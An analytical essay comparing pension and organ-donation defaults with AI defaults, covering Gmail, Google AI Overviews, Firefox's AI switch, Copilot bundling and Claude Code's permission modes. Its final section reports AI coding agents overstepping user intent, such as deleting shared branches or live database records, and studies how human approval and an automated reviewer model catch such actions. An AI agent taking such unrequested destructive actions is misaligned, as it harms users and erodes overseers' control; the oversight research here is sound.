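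Pension defaults and AI defaults also differ in when people gain and lose from them. A pension contribution lowers take-home pay now and pays off decades later. An AI draft saves a few minutes today, while any loss of skill or control builds up slowly. People will probably abandon an AI default quickly if the drafts are bad. If the drafts are good, they may keep it without finding out whether they can still write a difficult reply themselves.

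Turning an AI feature off by default could have less lasting effect than it first seems. Employees hired under opt-in pension plans caught up with those enrolled automatically, partly because many had meant to save all along. If most people want the convenience of AI, those who start with a feature off will gradually turn it on, and the default will only have delayed their delegation. We can't learn from the pension studies how many people want that convenience.

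An employee who changes jobs starts on her new employer's default pension contribution, whatever she chose before, whereas an AI vendor can change the default in a product she is already using, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Choi and colleagues suggest letting a high contribution rate follow an employee to her next job. Similarly, if AI settings moved with a user between products, she would not have to refuse the same thing repeatedly.

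An AI default will probably last longer if turning it off means losing something else, as with the British pension minimum or Gmail's smart features. It may also last longer if using the feature changes what people want or can do. An employee who missed a year of pension contributions can save twice as much the next year, but a programmer who has let an agent write her code for a year may find that she works more slowly without it than she used to, so she has less to gain from turning it off.

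## Why did organ-donation defaults change registrations more than donations?

Pension defaults changed how much people saved, though less than the early studies suggested. Organ-donation defaults have a far larger effect on how many people are registered as donors, but a much smaller effect on how many become donors.

Under an opt-out law, also called presumed consent, people count as willing donors unless they object. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, describe one of the best-known examples of a default effect, which they first published in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors by default (opt-in), another read that they were (opt-out), and a third had to choose with no default. Anyone could change their status with a click. In the opt-in group, 42% agreed to be donors, compared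 with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% of those who had to choose.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared 11 European countries. The consent rate was 12% in Germany, which was opt-in, and 99.98% in Austria, which was opt-out. But the German figure is the share of people who signed up, while the Austrian figure is the share who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. Collins points out in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that well-known writers have misread the chart of these rates. The psychologist Dan Ariely, for instance, said it showed how many people were willing to donate.

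Johnson and Goldstein wrote of "apparent agreement" and also compared actual donation rates. After adjusting for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion, they estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, a difference of 16%. By contrast, the consent rate in Austria, which had opt-out, was eight times the rate in Germany, which had opt-in.

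### From the register to a transplant

A person's organs can reach a patient only if she dies in suitable conditions, usually in intensive care, and the default doesn't change where or how she dies. Hospital staff also have to identify her as a potential donor, her family usually has to agree, and surgeons have to recover organs that are fit to use.

England switched to opt-out in May 2020. According to *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, some had suggested that this could save 700 lives a year. In *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) report that a 2025 audit of intensive care units and emergency departments covered 27,865 deaths. Staff identified 5,714 potential donors, and 1,207 people became donors that year.

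Only 4% of England's residents have opted out, so consent is about 96% by the measure used in the 2003 chart, which showed 17% for the United Kingdom. But England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019, before it switched to an opt-out system, and 1,207 in 2025. Independent Living's *Organ donation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the national transplant service put organ donation on an urgent footing for the first time.

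The rules about which deaths qualify can also greatly affect the number of donors. *Potential for donation after circulatory death in Germany* examined seven university hospitals in Germany, where donors must be brain-dead. Allowing donation from patients whose hearts had stopped could have raised donor numbers by up to 45%, even counting only those with documented consent.

The default loses most of its effect on donations when doctors ask the family. *Differential impact of opt-in, opt-out policies on deceased organ donation rates* (Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado, 2022) sets out nine situations, in which the dead person and the family have each agreed, refused or expressed no view. Opt-in and opt-out lead to the same result in eight of them and differ only when neither the dead person nor the family has expressed a view.

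In 2018, the Netherlands was still opt-in. Of 1,039 potential donors there, 22% had agreed to donate, 15% had refused and 63% had left no decision. If doctors had ignored families, switching to opt-out would have raised the share whose organs they could take from 22% to 85%. But where the person had left no decision, the family agreed in 16% of all cases and refused in 43%. The family's view was also unknown in only the remaining 4%, so the switch could have added at most four percentage points.

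In most of the 21 countries with data, the figure was between 0% and 5%. Even then, doctors may not use their legal power to take organs. Officials in Belgium, Finland and Spain told Molina-Pérez and colleagues that doctors very rarely take organs when neither the dead person nor the family has expressed a view. In England, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, staff are advised not to go ahead if there is no registered decision and no family available, which is the one situation where the default would make a difference.

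These calculations cover only the direct effect of the default. A new law might also change what families say when doctors ask them.

### Why families discount silence

Suppose 60 of every 100 people are willing to donate. Under opt-in, 35 of those 60 register and none of the unwilling do, so a family that finds a registration knows the person wanted to donate. Under opt-out, 4 of the 40 unwilling people object and the other 96 people do nothing. If a family learns only that their relative did not object, the chance that the relative was willing is 60 in 96, or about 63%, compared with the 60% they would have estimated without checking the register.

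Kessler and Roth (2025) cite American data in which hospitals recovered organs far more often from potential donors who had registered than from those who hadn't. Among brain-dead patients, the gap was 33 to 44 percentage points. Registration can't account for all of it, because people who register are probably more likely to have families who approve of donation.

Jansen and colleagues found that fewer than half of families in England and the Netherlands agreed to donation when consent was presumed because the person had not registered a decision. England's overall family consent rate also fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that England's presumed-consent law was unlikely to have caused this fall, and public opinion of the health service worsened over the same years. Still, the law left families largely free to refuse. *What Does the Evaluation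 of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid any impression of an authoritarian state taking organs. They tried to respect both the dead person's decision and the family's right to override it.

The Dutch reform went further than England's by asking every adult to register a decision. People could say yes, say no or leave the decision to someone else, and those who didn't reply were recorded as having "no objection". Among potential donors with a known registration status, the share who had refused rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. The family consent rate also rose, from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025, partly because staff no longer approached many of the families of people who had said no. But across all potential donors, consent went from about 34% before the reform to 36% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

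### What happened to donations

Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, studied Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, which had all switched from opt-in to opt-out. They modelled yearly counts of deceased donors up to 2022, giving each country its own starting level and trend and allowing for the pandemic. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law. They estimated that switching lowered the odds by 1.7%, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. They also found no gradual acceleration after the switch.

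The study had usable data for only five of the 39 opt-out countries it identified, but its result fits the history of Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate. Spain adopted opt-out in 1979, but its donations began to rise only ten years later, after it had built a network of transplant coordinators.

Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They reviewed 14 studies comparing countries and estimated that donation rates were about 30% higher on average under presumed consent, although three studies found no clear difference. Most studies of countries before and after a switch to presumed consent also found increases. In Belgium, for example, kidney donations roughly doubled within three years of the 1986 law. In Chile, however, deceased donation fell by 29% over two years and more families refused.

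The disagreement arises partly because opt-out and opt-in countries differ in other ways that affect donation. In the sample used in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025), 10 of 16 opt-out countries had Catholic majorities, compared with 2 of 10 opt-in countries, and Catholic countries tend to have more deceased donors. Many of the studies that Steffel and colleagues reviewed adjusted for such differences, but there may be other differences that nobody measured.

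Before-and-after comparisons avoid that problem but can make an existing trend look like an effect of the law. If donation grows by 2.7% a year, it will be 30% higher after a decade even if the new law does nothing. Growth that slow can't explain a doubling in Belgium within three years, although those studies had no statistical controls and relied on small samples.

Opt-out laws also differ in strength. Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026), in *Opt In?*, assembled data from 94 countries and found that opt-out laws were associated with more donation only where authorities enforced them strictly and families had little power to object. Weaker laws had negligible or negative effects. Austria, which Steffel and colleagues describe as perhaps the strictest country, lets doctors recover organs from anyone who hasn't opted out, without consulting the family. Most recent reforms have been weak. The findings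 of a review that includes Austria in the 1980s and a study of recent switches could therefore both be correct for the laws they cover.

Chan and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants registered a choice and others decided on their behalf. Opt-in generally produced at least as many donations as opt-out, except when registering was costly and the person deciding also had little power to overrule the default.

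### Fewer living donors

People can also donate a kidney or part of their liver while alive. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) examined whether opt-out laws discourage this. It compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that stayed opt-in, which were used to estimate what would have happened without the switch. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people a year, which could be due to chance. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%.

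The size of the fall is very uncertain, ranging from 0.55 to 8.63 per million. England, Scotland and the Netherlands also switched in 2020 or 2021, during the pandemic. The comparison countries went through the pandemic too, but it may not have disrupted their hospitals to the same extent.

Güntürkün and colleagues ran a survey and three randomised experiments to explain the fall. The survey found that Austrians were less willing than Germans to give an organ to a friend or a stranger while alive, but equally willing to give one to close family. In an experiment with 1,721 people, opt-out reduced willingness to donate to friends, acquaintances and distant relatives only when participants read that registration was high. People seemed to infer that there were already enough organs. Participants in Switzerland, which has voted to adopt opt-out, were less likely to believe this if they read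 that opt-out would not solve the shortage.

This explanation probably can't account for a fall of 29%. In the figures that Güntürkün and colleagues cite, altruistic gifts made up 10% of living kidney donations in Britain and 7% in the United States. Even if they had all stopped, the fall would have been much smaller.

Felder and Abbasi suggest another reason is that relatives are under less pressure to give a kidney when more organs are available from deceased donors. In their 26 countries, opt-out was associated with about seven more transplants per million from deceased donors and about seven fewer from living ones, so the totals were almost identical. They attribute half of the gap in living donation to the supply of organs from deceased donors. This explanation only works if opt-out increases that supply, but neither Dallacker and colleagues nor Güntürkün and colleagues found a clear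 average increase in deceased donors in the countries that switched.

### What carries over to AI

An AI company can easily report a figure like Austria's. If a feature is on by default and 2% of users turn it off, 98% have it enabled. That 98% includes people who rely on the feature, people who ignore it and people who have never noticed it. For Gmail's drafted replies, the number of drafts people send is a better measure of delegation than the number of accounts with the setting on.

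Steffel and colleagues describe an experiment in which 4,005 British adults received an invitation to visit the official donor register. An opt-out version of the invitation raised agreement by 53%, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed a registration. An AI default could likewise change what people have formally agreed to without changing what they do.

Consent inferred from silence is also easier for others to set aside than an explicit choice, which could weaken defaults meant to protect people. When a hosting platform opts all its websites out of AI training, an AI company can argue that the setting reveals little about what any one owner wants, much as a Dutch family can argue that "no objection" reveals little about what their relative wanted. An employer who wants AI agents to stop asking for approval may also find it easier to overrule staff who kept the approval requirement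 by default than staff who chose it. People who care about such a protection have good reason to confirm it explicitly.

Defaults may also crowd out people's own checking. If a coding tool includes an AI reviewer by default, programmers may assume that someone has taken care of safety and read less of the code themselves. The donation studies don't test this, but a company could by telling some users how many errors the reviewer misses and seeing whether they check more of the code than other users do.

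The analogy fails for features that act as soon as they are on. Google's default puts a summary at the top of an email thread without needing anyone to fill the role that families and hospitals have in organ donation. Users can also see what the default does and object, unlike a dead donor. But an agent that runs commands without asking may finish before the user can object. An approval prompt has roughly the same role as the family in organ donation, so removing it makes the default more like strict opt-out, the kind that Chan and colleagues found to be associated with more donation.

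## What happens when an AI feature is switched on for everyone?

In an opt-out rollout, a company adds an AI feature to a product people already use. The feature comes with an update, so nobody has to install or agree to it. The company announces it in an email, a blog post or a pop-up. Anyone who doesn't want it has to change a setting or switch to another plan, and sometimes there is no way to refuse.

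When an AI feature is switched on for everyone, people who do nothing accept a change to something they already have, whereas a pension default only sets a new employee's starting point. People feel that the old version is theirs, so the endowment effect should work against the new feature at first. After a few months it may work in the feature's favour, because turning the feature off would then also feel like a loss. Complaints in the first weeks may therefore overstate how many people will still object a year later.

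Companies sometimes back down before then. Meta had paused an image generation tool on Instagram by late July 2026, when Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out* (2026) cited it as one of the controversial features behind a debate over automatically enabled AI. Like switching a tool on, pausing it is a decision made for everyone, and it takes the tool away from the people who liked it.

### How four rollouts compare

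The Gmail and Google Search cases showed two ways to refuse an AI feature. Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offer two others.

Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. According to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026), British customers first got Copilot at no extra charge, from January 2025. When their subscriptions came up for renewal, Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan that included Copilot unless they opted out. Existing customers could keep the old features at the old price on a "Classic" plan.

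Mozilla added a section called AI controls to Firefox's desktop settings in February 2026. Mozilla promised a single place to block current and future generative AI features, according to the announcement reproduced in FlowingData's *Firefox will provide option to turn off AI features* (2026).

| Product | What is on | How to refuse | What refusing costs | How long a refusal lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
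| Google Search | AI Overviews above the links | No off switch, but a filter shows only web links | An extra click | One search |
| Gmail, outside Europe and Japan | Thread summaries and a drafting tool | Untick "smart features" in the settings | Unrelated features, such as order tracking | Until the user turns it back on |
| Microsoft 365 for home use | Copilot, on a dearer plan | Move to the Classic plan | Copilot and later AI updates | Until Microsoft ends the plan |
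| Firefox on desktop | AI features such as translation | One switch in the settings | All AI features, including translation | Indefinitely, and it covers new features |

The last column matters more as companies add features. Suppose a company introduces five AI features in a year, each with its own off switch, and a user who wants none of them has an 80% chance of finding and using each switch. The chance that she turns off all five is only 33%, whereas with a single switch like Firefox's she would have to succeed only once.

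### Firefox's off switch

When Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became Mozilla's chief executive, he told interviewers that he wanted to bring AI into Firefox and that the features would be optional. Many users were still furious. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) writes that one of his first decisions was to build a switch to turn off all the AI features, and that Mozilla brought it forward after the backlash.

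In the months after Firefox launched its AI kill switch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. Users were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI than features like translation. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* gives the same figures and treats the 3% as additional to the 1%, which would mean that about 96% changed nothing.

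Even a small percentage of Firefox's users is easily enough people to cause a loud backlash, so the anger is consistent with the finding that few people turned AI off. Firefox has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *Firefox is becoming an AI‑powered browser*. If the 1% applied to all of them, 2 million people would have turned AI off. The real number is probably lower, because the switch is in the desktop version.

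The other 96% are harder to interpret. The 1% depends on how many people knew about the switch and how many of them wanted AI off. The published figures would be the same if every Firefox user knew about the switch and only 1% wanted AI off badly enough to use it, or if only 2% knew and half of them wanted AI off that badly.

There are at least four possible explanations. People may be content with the features. They may not know about the switch. They may be indifferent, because they never use the features and the features don't get in their way. Or they may value having the switch without wanting to use it now. Mozilla could distinguish these explanations with usage data and two experiments on randomly chosen users. In one, it would require users to choose whether to keep AI on. In the other, it would remove the switch and tell users it was gone.

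| Reading | Use of the AI features | If users have to choose | If Mozilla removes the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | High | Few turn AI off | Few object |
| Inattention | Low among those who would refuse | Many more turn AI off | Many object once they know |
| Indifference | Low | Many pick whatever is quickest | Few object |
| Valuing the option | High or low | Few turn AI off | Many object or leave Firefox |

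Mozilla could also count how many people open the AI controls section. If 5% of users have opened it, a fifth of those who saw the switch used it. But people who go looking for an off switch are more likely than others to want one, so that fraction would overstate dislike of AI among users in general.

Enzor-DeMeo does not believe that users are content. He cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. He concludes that people care more about being able to opt out than about doing so. He may be right, but distrust of AI companies in general is weak evidence that someone minds a translation button in her browser. The backlash is better evidence for his view, though only for the people who took part.

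Inattention could explain the low figure only if it were much more common than in the search-engine experiment, where about a third of users never considered the setting. If two thirds of Firefox users had considered the AI switch, a figure of 1% would mean that only 1.5% wanted AI off. If 20% had wanted AI off, no more than 5% could have considered the switch. That is possible, because the switch is in a settings menu, which many people never open.

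The figure also depends on what the switch turns off. Dataconomy reports that Firefox's sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude is off until a user activates it, so people who dislike chatbots have less reason to use the switch than they would in a browser that opened one automatically. And some of the people who disliked AI most may have left Firefox before the switch arrived. So we can't use the 1% to predict how many people would refuse a more intrusive feature in another product.

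### Enabled, seen and used

Firefox's figures show how many people have AI features enabled, but not how many have seen or used them.

Google turns on AI Overviews for everyone who searches where the feature is available. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview only 1% of the time, so people who relied on the answer rarely checked where it came from.

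These differences might arise because Google shows Overviews for questions that people can settle quickly anyway. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of searches, but they say their data can't establish cause. They collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers ran a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual.

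For searches that triggered an Overview, people in the control group clicked on 0.38 outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 in the group without Overviews. For other searches, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups behaved almost identically. In a later version of the analysis, Agarwal and Sen reported a 39.8% fall in clicks.

Their figures also give a rough estimate of use. When an Overview appeared, 72% of searches ended without a click on an outside website. Without the Overview, 54% would have. The Overview therefore replaced a visit to a website in about 18 of every 100 searches where it appeared. This misses some delegation, because some people may have read the Overview instead of comparing the short extracts under the links. But 18% is a much better measure of what the default changed than the 100% of users who have the feature enabled or the 72% of searches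 that ended without a click.

By early 2026, Overviews appeared in about 42% of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's study, up from 18% in the Pew data from a year earlier. The two studies covered different people, which may explain some of the increase. Google can increase how much people delegate by showing Overviews for more searches, without users changing a setting. At 42%, Overviews reduce website visits by about 10 per 100 searches.

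The effect of an AI Overview on clicks seems to depend on its position on the page. When an Overview was at the top, people made 0.32 clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. When it was lower down, hiding it made no difference. Google doesn't place Overviews at random, so the searches with lower ones may differ in other ways. But if position is the cause, Google could restore nearly all of the lost clicks to websites by moving Overviews down the page, where people could still scroll to them.

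### Did people want the summaries?

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants about their searches. People without Overviews were as satisfied as the control group and found information just as easily. More than 95% of both groups said they had noticed no change or were unsure.

This is some of the most direct evidence from any AI product that people delegate because of defaults. The Overviews cut people's visits to other websites by more than a third, yet people did not miss them once they were removed. If people had been delegating because they strongly preferred to, the removal should have annoyed them.

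The survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect a benefit of a few seconds per search, which would add up over a year. Participants also couldn't report errors they never noticed, whether in an Overview or on a website. And because Google offers no off switch, the experiment doesn't show how many people would use one. The results do suggest that many would not care much either way, which fits the interpretation of the Firefox figures as a sign of indifference.

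People cared much more about a bigger change. Agarwal and Sen sent every search by a third group of 295 people to Google's AI Mode, which replaces the ordinary results page with a chatbot. Many more of them dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, although leaving early meant losing a bonus payment, and some installed other software that forced Google back to plain web results.

Participants in all three groups came from the same pool, so a greater dislike of AI in one group doesn't explain the difference. AI Mode was impossible to miss and further from what people were used to. Similarly, employees tended to leave pension plans when the default contribution was far from what they wanted. A company may therefore meet less resistance if it introduces AI in small steps than if it makes the same change all at once, even if users would prefer neither.

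### When people ignore the assistant they are given

People don't necessarily use an assistant that is put in front of them. Copilot is widely available in American offices. In a July 2026 survey reported in Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, 45% of businesses had it "approved or in active use", and it was the leading assistant among companies with at least 1,000 employees. The business version has more than 30 million paid licences, according to the headline of Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Copilot supera i 30 milioni di licenze a pagamento*.

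But TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate* (2026) reports that Copilot has stayed at roughly 1% of the time that office workers in one dataset spend on AI tools. Google's Gemini had 14.38% in 2026 and Anthropic's Claude had 8.56%.

Morning Consult's survey counts a tool that is only approved the same as one that staff use all day, while the time-tracking data measures use. The offices in that data may not be typical, and tracking software may miss Copilot when people use it inside Word or Excel. Even so, if people used whichever assistant came with their software, a tool available in nearly half of businesses should have accounted for more than 1% of the time.

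A poll by Blind, an anonymous forum for professionals, offers similar evidence. According to The American Bazaar, 31.7% of respondents named Claude as their main AI tool at work, although large technology companies were pushing their own products. The respondents were not a random sample, however, and some of their employers may have supplied Claude, so those employees may have been following a different default rather than choosing for themselves.

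Defaults probably matter less for chat assistants at work because people have to open one and type a request to use it. They see at once whether the answer is any good, and if a rival does better, they have a reason to use the rival next time. An AI Overview appears without being requested, before the alternatives. The idea that people use a tool because they prefer it therefore fits chat assistants at work better than search summaries.

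Being given an assistant at work does seem to increase personal use. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* estimates that exposure at work raises personal use of Copilot by 10 percentage points. The increase is 9 points for Gemini, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity, but only 4 for ChatGPT, which most people already knew. As with Bing, some people may have liked a tool once they tried it. But PYMNTS did not assign tools at random, so people exposed to an assistant at work may have been more likely to use one at home anyway.

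Employers' subscriptions raise a similar problem. *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that 76% of workers with an employer-provided subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for themselves and 38% of those who used free versions. Epoch AI notes that it isn't clear whether employers or workers drive this. An employer may get staff to use AI by paying for it, or may pay because staff already use it.

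### Paying for a feature by default

When a company bundles an AI feature with a price rise, people who do nothing pay for it whether or not they use it. The best-documented case is Microsoft 365 in Australia. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over how it had told roughly 2.7 million subscribers about Copilot.

The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* reports that after Microsoft added Copilot, the annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 (45%) and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179 (29%). Microsoft sent two emails to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically and published a blog post. The ACCC alleges that these messages gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

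Subscribers had a third option, the Classic plan, which kept their existing features at the old price, but they learned of it only if they went to their account, selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plan so that more people would stay on the higher-priced one.

If all 2.7 million had renewed, they would have paid at least A$108 million more a year in total, but their renewals would be weak evidence of how much they wanted Copilot. Someone who read both emails carefully and didn't want it could still reasonably have paid, because she needed Word and didn't know she could keep it for less. This wouldn't be inattention in the usual sense, since she had noticed the change.

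Even a subscriber who knew about the Classic plan might have paid the extra A$50, because starting to cancel software that holds your documents probably feels riskier than changing a search engine.

Microsoft disputes the case. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft admits in its defence that neither the emails nor the original blog post mentioned the Classic plan. But it argues that subscribers expect software to keep changing, and that adding Copilot was part of that change. It describes the Classic plan as a temporary offer, without later AI updates, for people who were about to leave, and argues that a cancellation page was therefore the natural place for it. Microsoft also points out that a blog post and a support article told existing subscribers about the plan in January 2025.

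Maddocks expects these arguments to be hard to sustain, because Australian courts judge a message by the overall impression it gives an ordinary consumer. A later article does not necessarily correct an email that seemed to list all the options. Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026, and the court has yet to rule.

Microsoft apologised and offered refunds soon after the ACCC sued, as iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports. Under the refund offer, subscribers who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan by default. Comparing how many people switched before and after the offer would help to show how many had stayed only because they didn't know about the Classic plan.

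Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026. The British Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without. The CMA says on its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), that it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year.

Bundling can also increase use among people who never wanted to buy the feature. Once a subscriber has paid for Copilot, trying it costs little or nothing more, so price no longer deters her. If she ignores it, she pays A$50 a year for a feature she doesn't use, and Microsoft can still count her as a customer with Copilot.

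Microsoft is now changing another default for businesses. In October 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft's resellers were preparing for usage-based billing to be on by default for eligible services under Microsoft 365 Copilot Business licences. The number of Copilot customers using such billing had already grown by more than 75% in the quarter to September, before the new default could have had any effect. A company billed this way doesn't pay for services its staff don't use. But an employee who hands a task to an AI agent may never see the bill, so the cost gives her little reason to do the task herself.

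## What happens when an AI agent stops asking for permission?

Gmail and Microsoft 365 users had to opt out of an AI feature, but under Claude Code's old default, programmers had to opt in to let the agent work alone. When Anthropic reversed that default in August 2026, it published unusually detailed figures on how people had behaved under the old one.

### How an action gets approved

In manual mode, the old default, the agent asks for permission before most file edits and shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to deleting them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it also asks before most actions that reach the network, but not before reading files in the project folder.

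A user who tires of the prompts can give standing permission for some actions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a "don't ask again" option, and users can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance. They can even turn off nearly all the prompts, though Anthropic recommends this only on isolated machines.

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews only some of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program lets through actions that can't change anything and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions go to the second model, which makes a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything that check flagged. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the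 second step reduced this to 0.4%.

The second model has to judge whether the user's words cover the agent's next action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, she may want it to delete only the copies on her own computer, so the model should block it from deleting the shared ones. In March 2026 the model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of those it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission.

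### What users did under the old default

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40% of their sessions.

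Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

The rise from 20% to 40% may overstate how much individual users changed. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted a more independent agent from the start.

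By June 2026, users commonly changed the default permission settings. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Among active users of the terminal version, 49.5% had written a standing permission rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Of these rules, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% were broad enough that Anthropic considers them equivalent in practice.

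By contrast, only about 4% of Firefox users turned off any AI features. The formula for who leaves a default helps explain the difference. Each prompt reminded Claude Code users that they had a choice, so few can have failed to notice it. Leaving was also easy, and the gain from leaving grew with every interruption, which could happen dozens of times a day. A Firefox user who ignores the AI settings loses almost nothing by staying with the default.

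This also makes their motives harder to infer. Someone who turned off the prompts clearly wanted fewer interruptions, but she may not have wanted the agent to decide by itself whether to delete a file. Until Anthropic introduced auto mode, users had no easy way to stop the interruptions while keeping a check on risky actions.

### What a high approval rate shows

When users did see a prompt, they approved the action 97% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were approving reflexively, which is known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone doesn't show that, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% deserved a refusal. Automated reviewers, which don't get fatigued, can have high approval rates too. OpenAI says the optional one in its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the actions it checks.

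Other measurements can help distinguish people who pay attention to what they approve from those who approve out of habit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one, and testing whether they notice a faulty proposal among good ones. It argues that if their approvals are a formality, the agent is in effect more autonomous than its settings indicate.

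In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Only 21% often did so for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or outside services.

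Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a gap that could be due to chance). Those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

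Wu and colleagues point out that developers can reread a code change later because it stays on the screen, but to answer a permission prompt they have to predict, in the middle of a task, what a command will do. Developers who had given their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the remaining prompts, so the prompts were a weaker safeguard for the agents that did more on their own.

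These are self-reports from volunteers, and a quick approval can be sensible if the command is familiar. The survey can't measure how many dangerous commands people miss.

### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic tried to measure this in a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. If a tester approved it, nothing harmful ran.

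The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the danger, from which we can work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If people like them had checked every command after auto mode, the share caught would have risen by less than one percentage point.

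Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even early on the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and others had little reason to care.

The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so their own code was never at risk. A programmer connected to her company's customer database has much more to lose, and she knows which files matter. Anthropic also sells the product and was about to change its default, so it had an interest in the result. A clearly dangerous command may also be easier for an automated reviewer to recognise than the more ambiguous commands that come up in real work.

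Still, people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. So auto mode probably does better than a typical user who clicks through prompts, though the experiment provides little evidence about careful users. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

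Weaker evidence from real sessions points the same way. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and we can't infer from flagged sessions how common such harm is overall.

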